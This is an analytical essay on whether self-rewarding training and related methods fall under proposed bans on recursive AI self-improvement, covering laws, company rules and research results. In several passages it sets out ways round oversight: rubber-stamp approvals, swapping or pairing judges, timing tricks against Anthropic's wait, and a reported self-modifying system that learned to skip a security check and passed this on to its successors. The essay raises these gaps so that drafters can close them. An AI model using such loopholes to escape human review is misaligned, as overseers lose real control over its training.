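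Bengio's more recent proposal is narrower than the line he signed. According to BOL News, he wants to ban *fully autonomous* RSI and objects to AI systems independently developing more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that a physics professor also criticized full autonomy, calling it "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

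Read strictly, "fully" excludes self-rewarding training as published and any other run that people designed. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently use "fully autonomous" in this strict sense, since both say that fully autonomous RSI has not happened yet. A wider reading, which emphasizes "meaningful human oversight", would cover a scripted run that produced a more capable model without anyone examining the intermediate versions, even if a person had designed the script. Bengio's proposal is the hardest of these to apply to self-rewarding training, because it also requires the result to be a more capable successor.

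### What counts as human review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), the only one of these proposals with a full legislative text, would set conditions on voluntary testing agreements but would not ban anything. Under these agreements, AI developers let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test their frontier models before release. NIST could sign an agreement only if it included tests of the model's ability to conduct AI research and development autonomously and required the developer to disclose, if NIST's director asks, how far it used AI to build the model. The director could, for example, request an estimate of how much of that use took place "without human review".

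Self-rewarding training would probably make little difference to the capability tests, but it would matter for the disclosure. The model's grades determine how its weights change, and that seems clearly to be a use of AI in the model's development.

Whether the use goes "without human review" depends on what people have to review. If someone must check each piece of the AI's work, self-rewarding training is almost entirely unreviewed, and no developer could realistically change that. A single round of Wu and colleagues' experiment produced about 385,000 judgments, which would take one person more than three working years to read at a minute each. If a person only has to evaluate the finished version, the same run counts as reviewed and adds nothing to the estimate.

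So the estimate could be close to 100% or close to zero for the same experiment, depending on what "review" means. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since the director can also request the method behind the estimate. That wouldn't settle the definition, but it would let NIST find out which one a company had chosen. The sponsors' statements suggest they are interested in more than grading. In his office's press release, Rep. George Whitesides talks about taking people "out of the driver's seat". *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the office of his Republican co-sponsor, refers to AI that helps develop new AI systems with limited human involvement.

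The bill would have a modest practical effect. A developer that didn't want to disclose anything could decline to sign an agreement. The bill also covers only systems that the director considers frontier, so an experiment on an old open model would fall outside it. PRIA's bill tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with one cosponsor and no votes. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

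A stronger rule may follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for RSI. The roundup describes RSI as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. "Little" is easier to satisfy than "fully autonomous", but the rule would need to specify how to measure involvement, because humans supply none of the labels in a self-rewarding loop yet make nearly all the decisions about how to train.

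### How researchers grade autonomy

Researchers have the same problem with vocabulary and have tried to solve it with scales. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. They distinguish three degrees of human involvement:

- With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change.
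- With a human *on* the loop, the signal for improvement arises automatically, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment.
- In a *closed* loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Chen and colleagues group self-rewarding training with other methods in which a model produces data, rewards or teaching signals that update its own weights. They find that nearly all the work they surveyed has a human on the loop. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits that description well, since the model supplied the grades and people examined the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is weaker evidence about AI companies, because outsiders see only what the companies publish.

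Self-rewarding training fits less neatly into the survey's main distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded methods improve a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI has no such evaluator and also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. The judge in self-rewarding training is neither fixed nor external, and meta-rewarding training goes further because it is also designed to improve the judge. Chen and colleagues consider closed loops that rewrite their own definition of "better" the most consequential category. Meta-rewarding training stays out of that category because people wrote the marking scheme and checked the results, but a developer could remove the checking without changing the algorithm.

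Developers don't always want more autonomy, though. Chen and colleagues also look at systems that criticise and revise their answers without changing their weights. Experiments showed that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Almost all the newer systems rely on an external signal, such as a code test or a database lookup, a change the survey calls "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

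A different test appears in Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They write learning as

$$h = \mathcal{A}(B, E)$$

where $E$ is the system's experience, $B$ its inductive bias (the preferences that guide its choice among the behaviours that would fit that experience), $\mathcal{A}$ the learning system and $h$ the behaviour it learns. RSI, on their definition, requires a system to improve $B$ autonomously and also to revise $U$, the function that updates $B$. Self-rewarding training revises very little of $U$. The judge changes, but the marking scheme, the rule for choosing pairs and the DPO loss stay as people set them.

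Pu and colleagues add that human approval may remain part of the process, which sets their view apart from the political proposals. The Beijing formula would allow a system to rewrite its own training method if it waited for permission each time and people also helped. For Pu and colleagues, that could still be RSI, because they are interested in whether the mechanism of improvement changes, and human approval doesn't affect that.

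A paper that Chinese researchers posted on 10 September grades systems from Level 1 to Level 5. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a scale on which people lead development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses, decide how to address them, and eventually improve the way they improve. Self-rewarding training belongs near the bottom of such a scale. The model of Yuan and colleagues never diagnosed a weakness. When it failed to improve at mathematics, the loop had no way to detect the failure or try something else.

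### An agent that chooses the training method

People gave A-Evolve-Training, a system from earlier in 2026, the task of improving a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Live Science reports that the system tested different training techniques over four rounds and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly.

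A-Evolve-Training is nearly the reverse of self-rewarding training. It took over much of the work of directing training, but it based its decisions on experimental results, and its success was measured by benchmark scores rather than its own judgments of the answers. The model of Yuan and colleagues made all the judgments but had no control over how its training worked. People can evidently be removed from one of these jobs without being removed from the other, so it would be a mistake to treat self-grading as an early stage in a single progression to full autonomy.

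Of the two, A-Evolve-Training is much closer to what Khanna and Bengio describe, but it still falls well short. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving programs have existed for decades, and that the hard part is autonomous research good enough to produce more powerful successors. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that responsibility passes to AI gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built. If she is right, there may be no clear point at which a ban on "full" autonomy would take effect.

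### Two hard cases

An agent that chooses among training techniques could choose self-rewarding training. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its chatbot more helpful by Monday. The agent decides on a self-rewarding run, writes a marking scheme, starts the first round on Friday evening and stops training on Sunday when the scores level off. At another company, people design the run, and an employee clicks "approve" after every round without looking at anything.

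| Set-up | Who grades the answers | Who lets each round go ahead | Who decides what to train, how and when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding training as published | The model | People, with Claude 2 choosing the checkpoint | People |
| The same run as a script | The model | Nobody | People, in advance |
| An employee clicks "approve" | The model | A person, in name only | People, in advance |
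| An agent launches the run | The model | The agent | The agent, within a goal that people set |

The agent's training algorithm and resulting weights could be identical to those in the published experiment, yet most of the verdicts change. Nobody explicitly approved or assisted with this training run, so it breaches the Beijing red line on almost any reading, at least if the agent and the chatbot are the same model. The "and" version of Khanna's bill becomes easier to apply, because the agent wrote the marking scheme and so set the objective. Under the Monitoring Act, the company would have to count the whole weekend as AI development without human review, unless someone examined the result on Monday. Only Bengio's ban still leaves room for argument, because a person set the goal. That argument would not be available if the agent had launched the run without any request.

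Most of the narrow readings cover a training method when an agent chooses it but not when a researcher does, so a rule about autonomy can't work from a list of forbidden methods. An inspector would need to see the record of who made the decisions, not just the code.

Most of the proposed wording deals poorly with the employee who just clicks "approve". The click is a human input, so the run escapes a ban on AI that improves itself "without human input". The click is also explicit human approval, and the people who set up the run provided assistance, so the run satisfies the letter of the Beijing red line. The run isn't "fully autonomous" either. Only the Monitoring Act handles the case well, because "review" normally implies that someone has looked. Bengio's reference to meaningful oversight would also cover it if a statute included that phrase.

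### When the human is a formality

A company could avoid a ban on training loops that run without humans by hiring someone to click "approve" after each round. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on human involvement. The same problem can arise without bad faith, because a person who has approved forty harmless rounds will probably give the forty-first very little attention.

The usual reply is that this problem has come up in law before. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people, such as refusals of credit, that rest solely on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a company can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without really influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely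 automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

In 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated credit scores while banks made the final decisions on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Self-rewarding training is closely parallel, because an employee may formally decide whether a new version goes ahead, but the model's scores have already determined what that version is like.

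Under this approach, the employee's clicks would not count, and a regulator would treat the run the same way as the script. That seems right. A drafter can deal with sham approval in a few words, by requiring meaningful human control instead of human input.

The analogy has limits. Data protection law works partly because a person who is refused a loan has a reason to complain. No one is notified of a training round, so someone else would have to check it. Khanna's plan might address this by placing independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, who Stan reports would have to report directly to a new federal agency. The plan would also create criminal penalties for employees who disable the logging that the auditors would need.

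It is also less obvious what a competent reviewer of a training round should examine. There are too many judgments to read them all, and checking the scores is not enough, since scores also rise when the judge becomes more lenient. Pu and colleagues describe a worse case, from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure. After training on tampered tasks, the system added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of training on untampered tasks. A reviewer who looked only at benchmark results could easily have approved every version.

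For a self-rewarding run, meaningful review would probably mean reading a random sample of answers and judgments, comparing each new version with the last on tests that the model doesn't grade, and being able to revert to the previous version. Wu and colleagues did much of this as part of their ordinary research. Such review is practical for four rounds, but if an agent ran hundreds of small experiments over a weekend, a company would be tempted to hand the review to another AI. The question of who is in control would then apply to the reviewing AI as well.

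## Whether the model improves itself, a successor or another model

An agent that launches self-rewarding training of a chatbot breaches the Beijing red line if the agent and the chatbot are the same model. Whether they are the same model is hard to establish because each round of training changes the chatbot's weights. Anyone who wants to ban AI that improves "itself" has to decide whether a model with new weights is still the same AI.

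### Three readings of "itself"

Yuan and colleagues' model has three versions, M1, M2 and M3. M1 writes answers and grades them, and DPO then adjusts a copy of M1's weights to produce M2. The same process turns a copy of M2 into M3.

On the narrowest reading, an AI improves itself only if the same system that does the work gets better. M1 doesn't meet this test, because its weights stay fixed throughout the round. DPO needs an unchanged M1 as the reference model while it trains M2, so the two models exist side by side during training. On this reading, M1 improves M2 and M2 improves M3, but no model improves itself.

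However, this result depends on how an engineer saves the model's weights. Suppose a program has the model grade a small batch of answers, immediately updates the weights, overwrites the old ones and uses the new ones to grade the next batch. The narrow reading covers this case because a single running system gets better. The published method would do nearly the same thing if its rounds were very short. Legislators are unlikely to want a ban to depend on this difference.

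A more natural reading treats M1, M2 and M3 as versions of one AI, much as people speak of a phone's operating system before and after an update. They are versions of the same AI because training made M2 by adjusting M1's weights, and M3 by adjusting M2's. Self-rewarding training easily fits this reading.

A developer can easily break the line of descent, though. In STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. Each round starts again from the original model, to keep it from fitting its own earlier examples too closely. If someone ran self-rewarding training this way, M3 would be the original model trained on the pairs that M2 had graded, so it would not descend from M2 even though M2's judgments had shaped it.

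A ban on a model improving "itself" that went by descent would also exclude the case that worries people most, an AI that builds its own replacement. Companies often train a new flagship model from random weights. If Claude designed the next Claude from beginning to end and training started afresh, neither model would descend from the other, so Claude would not count as having improved itself. Good's machines don't improve themselves in this sense either, since each one builds another. Yet the ban would cover a model that grades its own essays in training. Anthropic avoids the problem by defining RSI in terms of a successor.

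Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would in principle have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people have reason to fear AI more capable than they are. If that is right, the AI might regard its improved version as a rival, which is another reason to doubt that a successor is the same AI. But the argument concerns AIs that can choose whether to improve themselves, and M1 had no such choice. A regulator also doesn't have to take M1's point of view when deciding whether a successor is the same AI.

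Under the widest reading, any case of an AI making an AI better counts as recursive self-improvement, whether or not they are the same model. That includes M1 improving M2, Llama 2-Chat writing the practice requests, and a reward model scoring answers in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) summarises the Beijing red line as covering AI that improves itself or "other AI systems". The original mentions other systems only if they are new and of similar or greater ability, so a strong model that improves a much weaker one falls under the summary but probably not under the original.

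### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes a restriction that covers AIs improving either themselves or other models, with or without human direction. The restriction, "No AIs improving AIs", is one of the safety conditions in its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) summarises the plan as a proposal for immediate national action and an international treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the condition in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that AIs that can improve themselves, or that people can use to improve other AIs, will easily break out of any other limits a government sets.

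Since "AI" can mean almost any clever software, ControlAI narrowed the condition to cases where one "found system" improves another. A found system, such as a language model, has weights found by mathematical optimization, unlike ordinary software, which people write line by line. Nobody designs the weights or can tell from them what the model will do. People may still improve AIs, and handwritten code may still optimize other handwritten code.

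The plan also lets a language model make small contributions, such as writing a trivial function or correcting a programmer's typos, but the model may not play a major role in research or development that improves AI. The plan forbids a model from helping to train itself by optimising its own parameters.

Self-rewarding training therefore appears to violate the condition. Optimization produced the weights of both M1 and M2, so both are found systems. M1 labelled every pair that M2 learned from, which is not a trivial function, and M2 was better than M1. Handwritten code, in this case the DPO program, changes the weights in every training run, so if a developer could use that as a defence, the condition would never apply to training.

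By the same reasoning, Miotti's condition would also forbid reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model is a found system too and scores every answer that the language model learns from. Miotti doesn't suggest this in the interview, where he criticises the method because he thinks it won't keep a superintelligence under control. One could argue that reward models should be exempt because they only pass on human preferences. But M1's scores also derive from human rankings, through the judging examples, so the same argument would support exempting self-rewarding training, though less strongly.

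Miotti's own examples are further from the boundary. He would forbid GPT-4 from helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5. He would allow AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, and he said the policy doesn't cover AI in chip design. When the interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write some code, Miotti answered that such uses lie on a spectrum, that the danger grows with the amount of work people delegate, and that courts would have to deal with the edge cases. (Critics doubt that the condition is worth its cost.)

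ControlAI words the prohibition less carefully in a brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the capabilities a regulator should prohibit, and elsewhere says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly ones that people didn't write directly.

These two passages leave a gap. If M2 is a different system from M1, the ban on improving *other* systems covers the training, with or without human control. If M2 is the same system, that ban doesn't apply, and the remaining one covers only autonomous self-improvement. A company accused of violating the rules in this brief would therefore argue that M1 and M2 are one AI, though under Khanna's ban on AI that improves itself it would argue that they are two. The heading over the second passage is again "No AIs Improving AIs", so ControlAI presumably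 didn't intend the gap.

The brief would require a training licence only above $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but its prohibitions would also apply below that threshold. By the usual estimate, training Llama 2 70B took less than a tenth of that amount. If a university group repeated Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the regulator could delete its model, and the group could even face prosecution.

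### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic has adopted a much lighter restriction. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this rule as a small first speed limit and includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full.

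Amodei would have the law set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic may also lengthen its own waiting period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

In the passages that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a future model builds its successor, which builds the next, and people neither intervene nor understand what is happening. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two. The rule depends on how old the new model is and what Anthropic uses it for, not on whether the model improves itself or something else.

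Suppose Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model on 1 March, and on 2 March the model starts grading its own answers for a self-rewarding run. The rule concerns what the company applies the model to, and an experiment meant to produce a more capable model is research with the forbidden aim. That is so even though grading isn't research in the usual sense, since the model tests no hypothesis and only produces labels for training. The case for an exception would be stronger if the run were a routine production step that Anthropic had carried out many times before.

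Amodei's legal version mostly removes this doubt because it doesn't mention research. During the wait, nobody could use the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", and a judge whose grades determine how the weights change clearly serves that purpose. But the legal version is narrower in another respect, because the model that benefits must be at the frontier. So from its first day, the new model could grade the answers of a small, cheap one.

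How the rule applies to the second round is less clear, because the judge, M2, is then a checkpoint that has existed for perhaps an hour. M2 has a full set of weights and can answer questions, so technically it is a model like any other. If the rule treats it as one, and it advances the frontier, it can't be used to grade anything for M3 for 14 days. A run of fifty rounds, each with its own wait, would take at least 700 days. With waits of 60 to 90 days, it would take roughly eight to twelve years, which is too long to be practical.

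If "model" instead means the finished product, M1, M2 and M3 are stages in a single training process, and the rule doesn't apply to the loop between them. Anthropic probably means this, because it refers to the days "after training each model". The restriction would then not cover any improvement a model makes to itself before its developer declares training finished.

It is similarly unclear when the wait should start. According to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, in the Central American business magazine Revista EyN, it begins once training has ended, but training can end more than once. Developers finish pre-training, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, and some keep adjusting a model after its release. If every adjustment restarted the wait, a company that updated its model weekly could never use it for capability research. If only the first ending counted, the company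 could wait until 15 March, put the model through several self-rewarding rounds and use the improved version for that research the same day. It would make sense to restart the wait only after a significant gain in capability, but someone would then have to test the checkpoints for such gains.

Outsiders could not easily tell which of these interpretations Anthropic follows. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that Amodei's essay mentions no one to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. It also objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capability research and which as safety work, which the rule exempts. For self-rewarding training, a log would be the main evidence, because an inspector can't tell from the finished weights which model graded the answers.

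Häggström's more basic objection is that the wait is far too short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from the point of no return, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 days. His sum assumes one wait per generation and no progress during the waits. The figure would be far larger if each checkpoint counted as a generation, but Anthropic has given no sign that it would apply the rule so strictly.

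### Swapping the judge

Developers can sometimes avoid a rule about self-improvement by having a different model do the grading. The simplest way is to keep the same judge throughout, so that M1 grades the answers in every round, including those that M2 and M3 write. Under the narrow reading, no model improves itself, but that was also true of the original experiment. Under a reading based on descent, M1 is training its own descendants, which is arguably still self-improvement even though the judge never gets better.

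Using an older checkpoint as the judge is a compromise. M1 grades M2's answers to train M3, M2 grades M3's answers to train M4, and so on, so the judge improves but stays one version behind the model it grades.

This arrangement could get around a waiting period if each checkpoint counted as a separate model with its own wait. Suppose a round takes one day, and the judge is always the checkpoint from fifteen days earlier. After a slow start, the loop runs at full speed with a slightly outdated judge. The newest version still writes the answers, which a regulator might consider a forbidden use. But in most reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it learns from, so this interpretation would restrict far more than self-grading.

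The clearest way to avoid a restriction on a model improving "itself" is to use another company's model as the judge. Wu and colleagues got worse results with an outside reward model than with the model's own judgments, but that is one comparison, and a much stronger outside judge might work just as well. Anthropic's own rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only models that Anthropic has trained. Amodei's proposed law would presumably cover a competitor's new frontier model too. ControlAI's condition applies in any case, because the outside judge is a found system.

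Finally, two models can judge each other. Suppose a developer makes two copies of M1, called A and B. A grades B's answers, B grades A's, and the developer trains each copy on the grades it receives. Neither model learns from its own judgments. After a few rounds, however, both may write better answers and give better grades. Each then supplies the other with better training data, so the feedback loop continues across the two models.

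| Judge | Who grades M2's answers | Same line of checkpoints? | Can the judge improve with the loop? | Would Anthropic's 14-day rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | M2 | Yes | Yes | Only if a checkpoint counts as a model |
| Frozen copy | M1 | Yes, an ancestor | No | Only while M1 is new |
| Older checkpoint | M1, then M2 in the next round | Yes, an ancestor | Yes, with a delay | Only while the judge is new |
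| Another company's model | An outside model | No | No, unless its owner improves it | No |
| Two models judge each other | The other model | No, though they may share an ancestor | Yes | Only if a checkpoint counts as a model |

*The last column assumes that Anthropic runs the training, that the models advance the frontier and that grading counts as research.*

A drafter could catch the pair by adding a few words, so that a ban on self-improvement also covers models that improve one another. This would be better than extending "itself" to any models with a common ancestor, which would go much too far. The thousands of variants people have made of Meta's Llama models would all count as one AI, and so would Llama 2-Chat 70B and the model it wrote requests for in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Without the extra words, a court might still apply the ban by treating A and B as parts of one system,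 but a developer could reasonably complain that nobody had warned it.

Another option is to ask whether the training makes the next judge better, regardless of which model that judge is. This test would cover the pair and, with some delay, the older checkpoint. It would exclude the frozen copy and the outside model, because those judges don't improve from anything the trained model learns. It matches Good's concern more closely than the word "itself" does. The drawback is that someone has to measure how good the judge is, and a regulator with a noisy measure could easily miss a gain as small as the one in the original experiment.

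### Changing the code or writing the data

Unlike all these variants, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not change a model's weights. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that contains the instructions, the tools for editing files and the rules for what to try next. The agent rewrites this program. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later versions can branch off from any agent in the archive. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model did not change.

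The agent improved itself in a fairly literal sense, since it edited code to get better at editing code. The gains were smaller when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, which is the equivalent of using a frozen judge. But a definition that requires a change to the model's own weights excludes the experiment.

As worded, Anthropic's rule might not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the rule protects against better future *models* and the Darwin Gödel Machine produces a better program around an existing one. If so, the company could have a new model rewrite its own tools on the first day of the wait. ControlAI's condition is more likely to apply, because the agent contains a found system that did the improving. But the new code is hard to classify, because people didn't write it and the kind of optimization that sets a model's weights didn't find it.

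SEAL (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, changes a model's weights using material the model writes itself. The model reads a passage and writes notes, mostly statements that follow from the text. The researchers fine-tune the model on the notes, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Notes that lead to more correct answers earn a reward, and over several rounds the model learns to write notes that are more useful for training it.

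The model in SEAL thus has more influence over its own training than a self-rewarding model that only grades answers to other people's requests, and on the reading by descent it clearly improves itself. But its training signal comes from questions with known answers, not from its own judgments. A regulator who looked for self-grading would find none, even though SEAL uses a great deal of AI-written training data.

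The SEAL experiments also compared notes written by the model being trained with notes written by another model. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone, 47.0% with notes it had learned to write, and 46.3% with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from another developer. A ban on AI that improves itself would apply to fine-tuning with the model's own notes but not with GPT-4.1's, while ControlAI's condition would apply to both.

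## Whether the loop improves general capability or a narrow skill

SEAL taught a model to write useful notes on a passage. This is a narrow skill, and there is little reason for a law aimed at dangerously capable AI to restrict it. What the model gets better at matters under such a law, and "better" can mean at least four things for a language model.

Training a model on its own judgments may teach it to follow instructions more closely and write clearer, fuller answers. It may make the model better at judging answers, at reasoning in one domain such as mathematics, or at tasks across many domains, including some that the training never covered. A model can easily improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, it can learn to write clearer proofs that are still wrong.

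The original self-rewarding experiment mostly produced the first kind of improvement, along with slightly better judging. Mathematical performance didn't improve, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it could even fall over successive rounds.

### Judging one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues put much of the blame on the judge. A score out of five suits an essay, but it is a poor way to mark a ten-step calculation that goes wrong at step six. They had GPT-4o mark mathematics in two ways. When it scored whole solutions, it agreed with people 32% of the time. When it compared two candidates for a single next step, it agreed 88% of the time. (The contrast flatters the second method a little, because a coin toss gets half of all pairwise choices right.)

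Their version of self-rewarding training therefore grades steps. The model proposes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The score of candidate $s_i$ is the number of other candidates it beats:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} O(s_i, s_j)$$

Here $O(s_i, s_j)$ is 1 if the model judges $s_i$ to be better than $s_j$, and 0 otherwise, so scores run from 0 to 5. The model adds the highest-scoring candidate to the solution and moves on to the next step. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates also form a training pair for DPO. If all six candidates tie, the model goes back a step.

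Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of training on the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family. The rounds used only 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. For comparison, they also ran ordinary self-rewarding training, which scores whole answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | 7B, whole answers | 7B, step by step | 72B, whole answers | 72B, step by step |
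|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1% | 36.1% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| After the prepared examples | 51.9% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Round 1 | 50.2% | 53.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Round 2 | 51.1% | 54.2% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Round 3 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 60.6% |

Over the three rounds, the larger model gained 4.7 points when it graded steps and lost 1.3 points when it graded whole answers. So this kind of loop can improve reasoning in one domain, at least if the model grades small enough parts of an answer.

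The larger model's average gain across the six benchmarks is less solid than it looks, because about four fifths of it comes from eight problems on two short competition papers. The model solved three more problems on AIME 2024, which has 30, and five more on AMC 2023, which has 40. On GSM8K and MATH, which are much bigger, it gained about one point each.

The models did not get better at judging. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 500 held-out comparisons, and the larger model got 95.6% right both before the first round and after the last, while the smaller one slipped from 92.8% to 92.2%. These figures look flat to within a few test items, although Zhang and colleagues describe judging and mathematics as rising together. The loop made the models better at solving problems but not at judging, so it falls far short of the machines Good described.

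The judge was already so accurate because Zhang and colleagues had trained it on about 4,200 filtered comparisons of solution steps. To produce these comparisons, they first trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a public dataset in which people had marked individual steps of solutions as right or wrong. The reward model picked out good and bad steps, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote comparisons of them. The researchers kept a comparison only if o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict regardless of which step came first. After this training, the model supplied every label itself. The experiment tested only mathematics, so it can't show whether the model became better or worse at anything else.

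### Judging as a general ability

A judge needs to know some chemistry to spot a mistake in a chemistry answer. A model that learns to judge well may therefore get better at other tasks too, in which case self-rewarding training could improve general capability. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea.

Training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers where the better answer was already known, and the model learned to imitate the GPT-4o judgments that were correct whichever answer came first. In the second stage, the model wrote six judgments for each pair GPT-4o had misjudged, and DPO trained it to prefer the judgments that matched the known labels. Each stage used about 20,000 examples.

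The model became much better at judging. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same raw model. On pairs that test reasoning, it scored 98.8% against 87.5%, but the two models tied on ordinary chat.

Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, the new model averaged 83.4 and Alibaba's version 83.1. These scores don't seem to confirm Yu and colleagues' claim that judge training improves general ability. The new model was ahead mainly on two sets of Chinese exam questions, and most of the judging instructions that the researchers had rewritten were in Chinese. It was slightly behind on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad English test of knowledge. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary material with no judging in it, so without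 scores for the raw model, nobody can tell how much the judging exercises added. It is safer to conclude that a model can become a much better judge without becoming worse at everything else.

A better judge did produce a better model. Yu and colleagues used their judge to choose training pairs for another of their models, and that model's score on the Chinese benchmark AlignBench rose from 7.20 to 7.60 out of ten. When GPT-4o chose the pairs, the score rose only to 7.40, even though GPT-4o also graded the benchmark.

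Yu and colleagues checked every training judgment against an existing label, so none of this was a closed loop. They want models eventually to improve through rewards the models give themselves, but they say they are still exploring that mechanism.

### Self-judging in large models

Both experiments were small. Self-judging has also become part of how companies train large general-purpose models, and there the judge gets more outside help.

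Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. On tasks where a program could check the result, such as mathematics and coding, Moonshot rewarded the model for passing. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, it used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward. K2 wrote several answers, then compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics described general qualities such as clarity, some forbade known tricks such as opening with praise for the user, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

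Moonshot first used existing preference data to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that a judge that stayed accurate on code would also keep judging poems sensibly. Whether accuracy carries over this way is an open question, and Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers when the subject is ambiguous.

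K2 was strong in many domains, and it solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. But it was first trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on a huge number of checkable tasks. Moonshot's technical report doesn't separate the effect of self-critique from the effects of this other training. K2 is therefore evidence that a model trained partly through self-critique can be broadly capable, but not that self-critique caused this.

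DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, comes closer to a real test because it relies on judgment for something difficult. A proof has no final number for a program to check. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians score AI-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. It used the scores to train a verifier, which writes an analysis of a proof and then scores it. The verifier's reward is

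$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $s$ is the mathematician's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout. The last factor comes from a second judge, the meta-verifier. DeepSeek added it because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the error. The meta-verifier checks whether the errors are really there, and it learned to do so from experts' ratings of such analyses. By its own measure, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

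This is very similar to the meta-judge of Wu and colleagues, which soon went wrong, except that there are mathematicians underneath.

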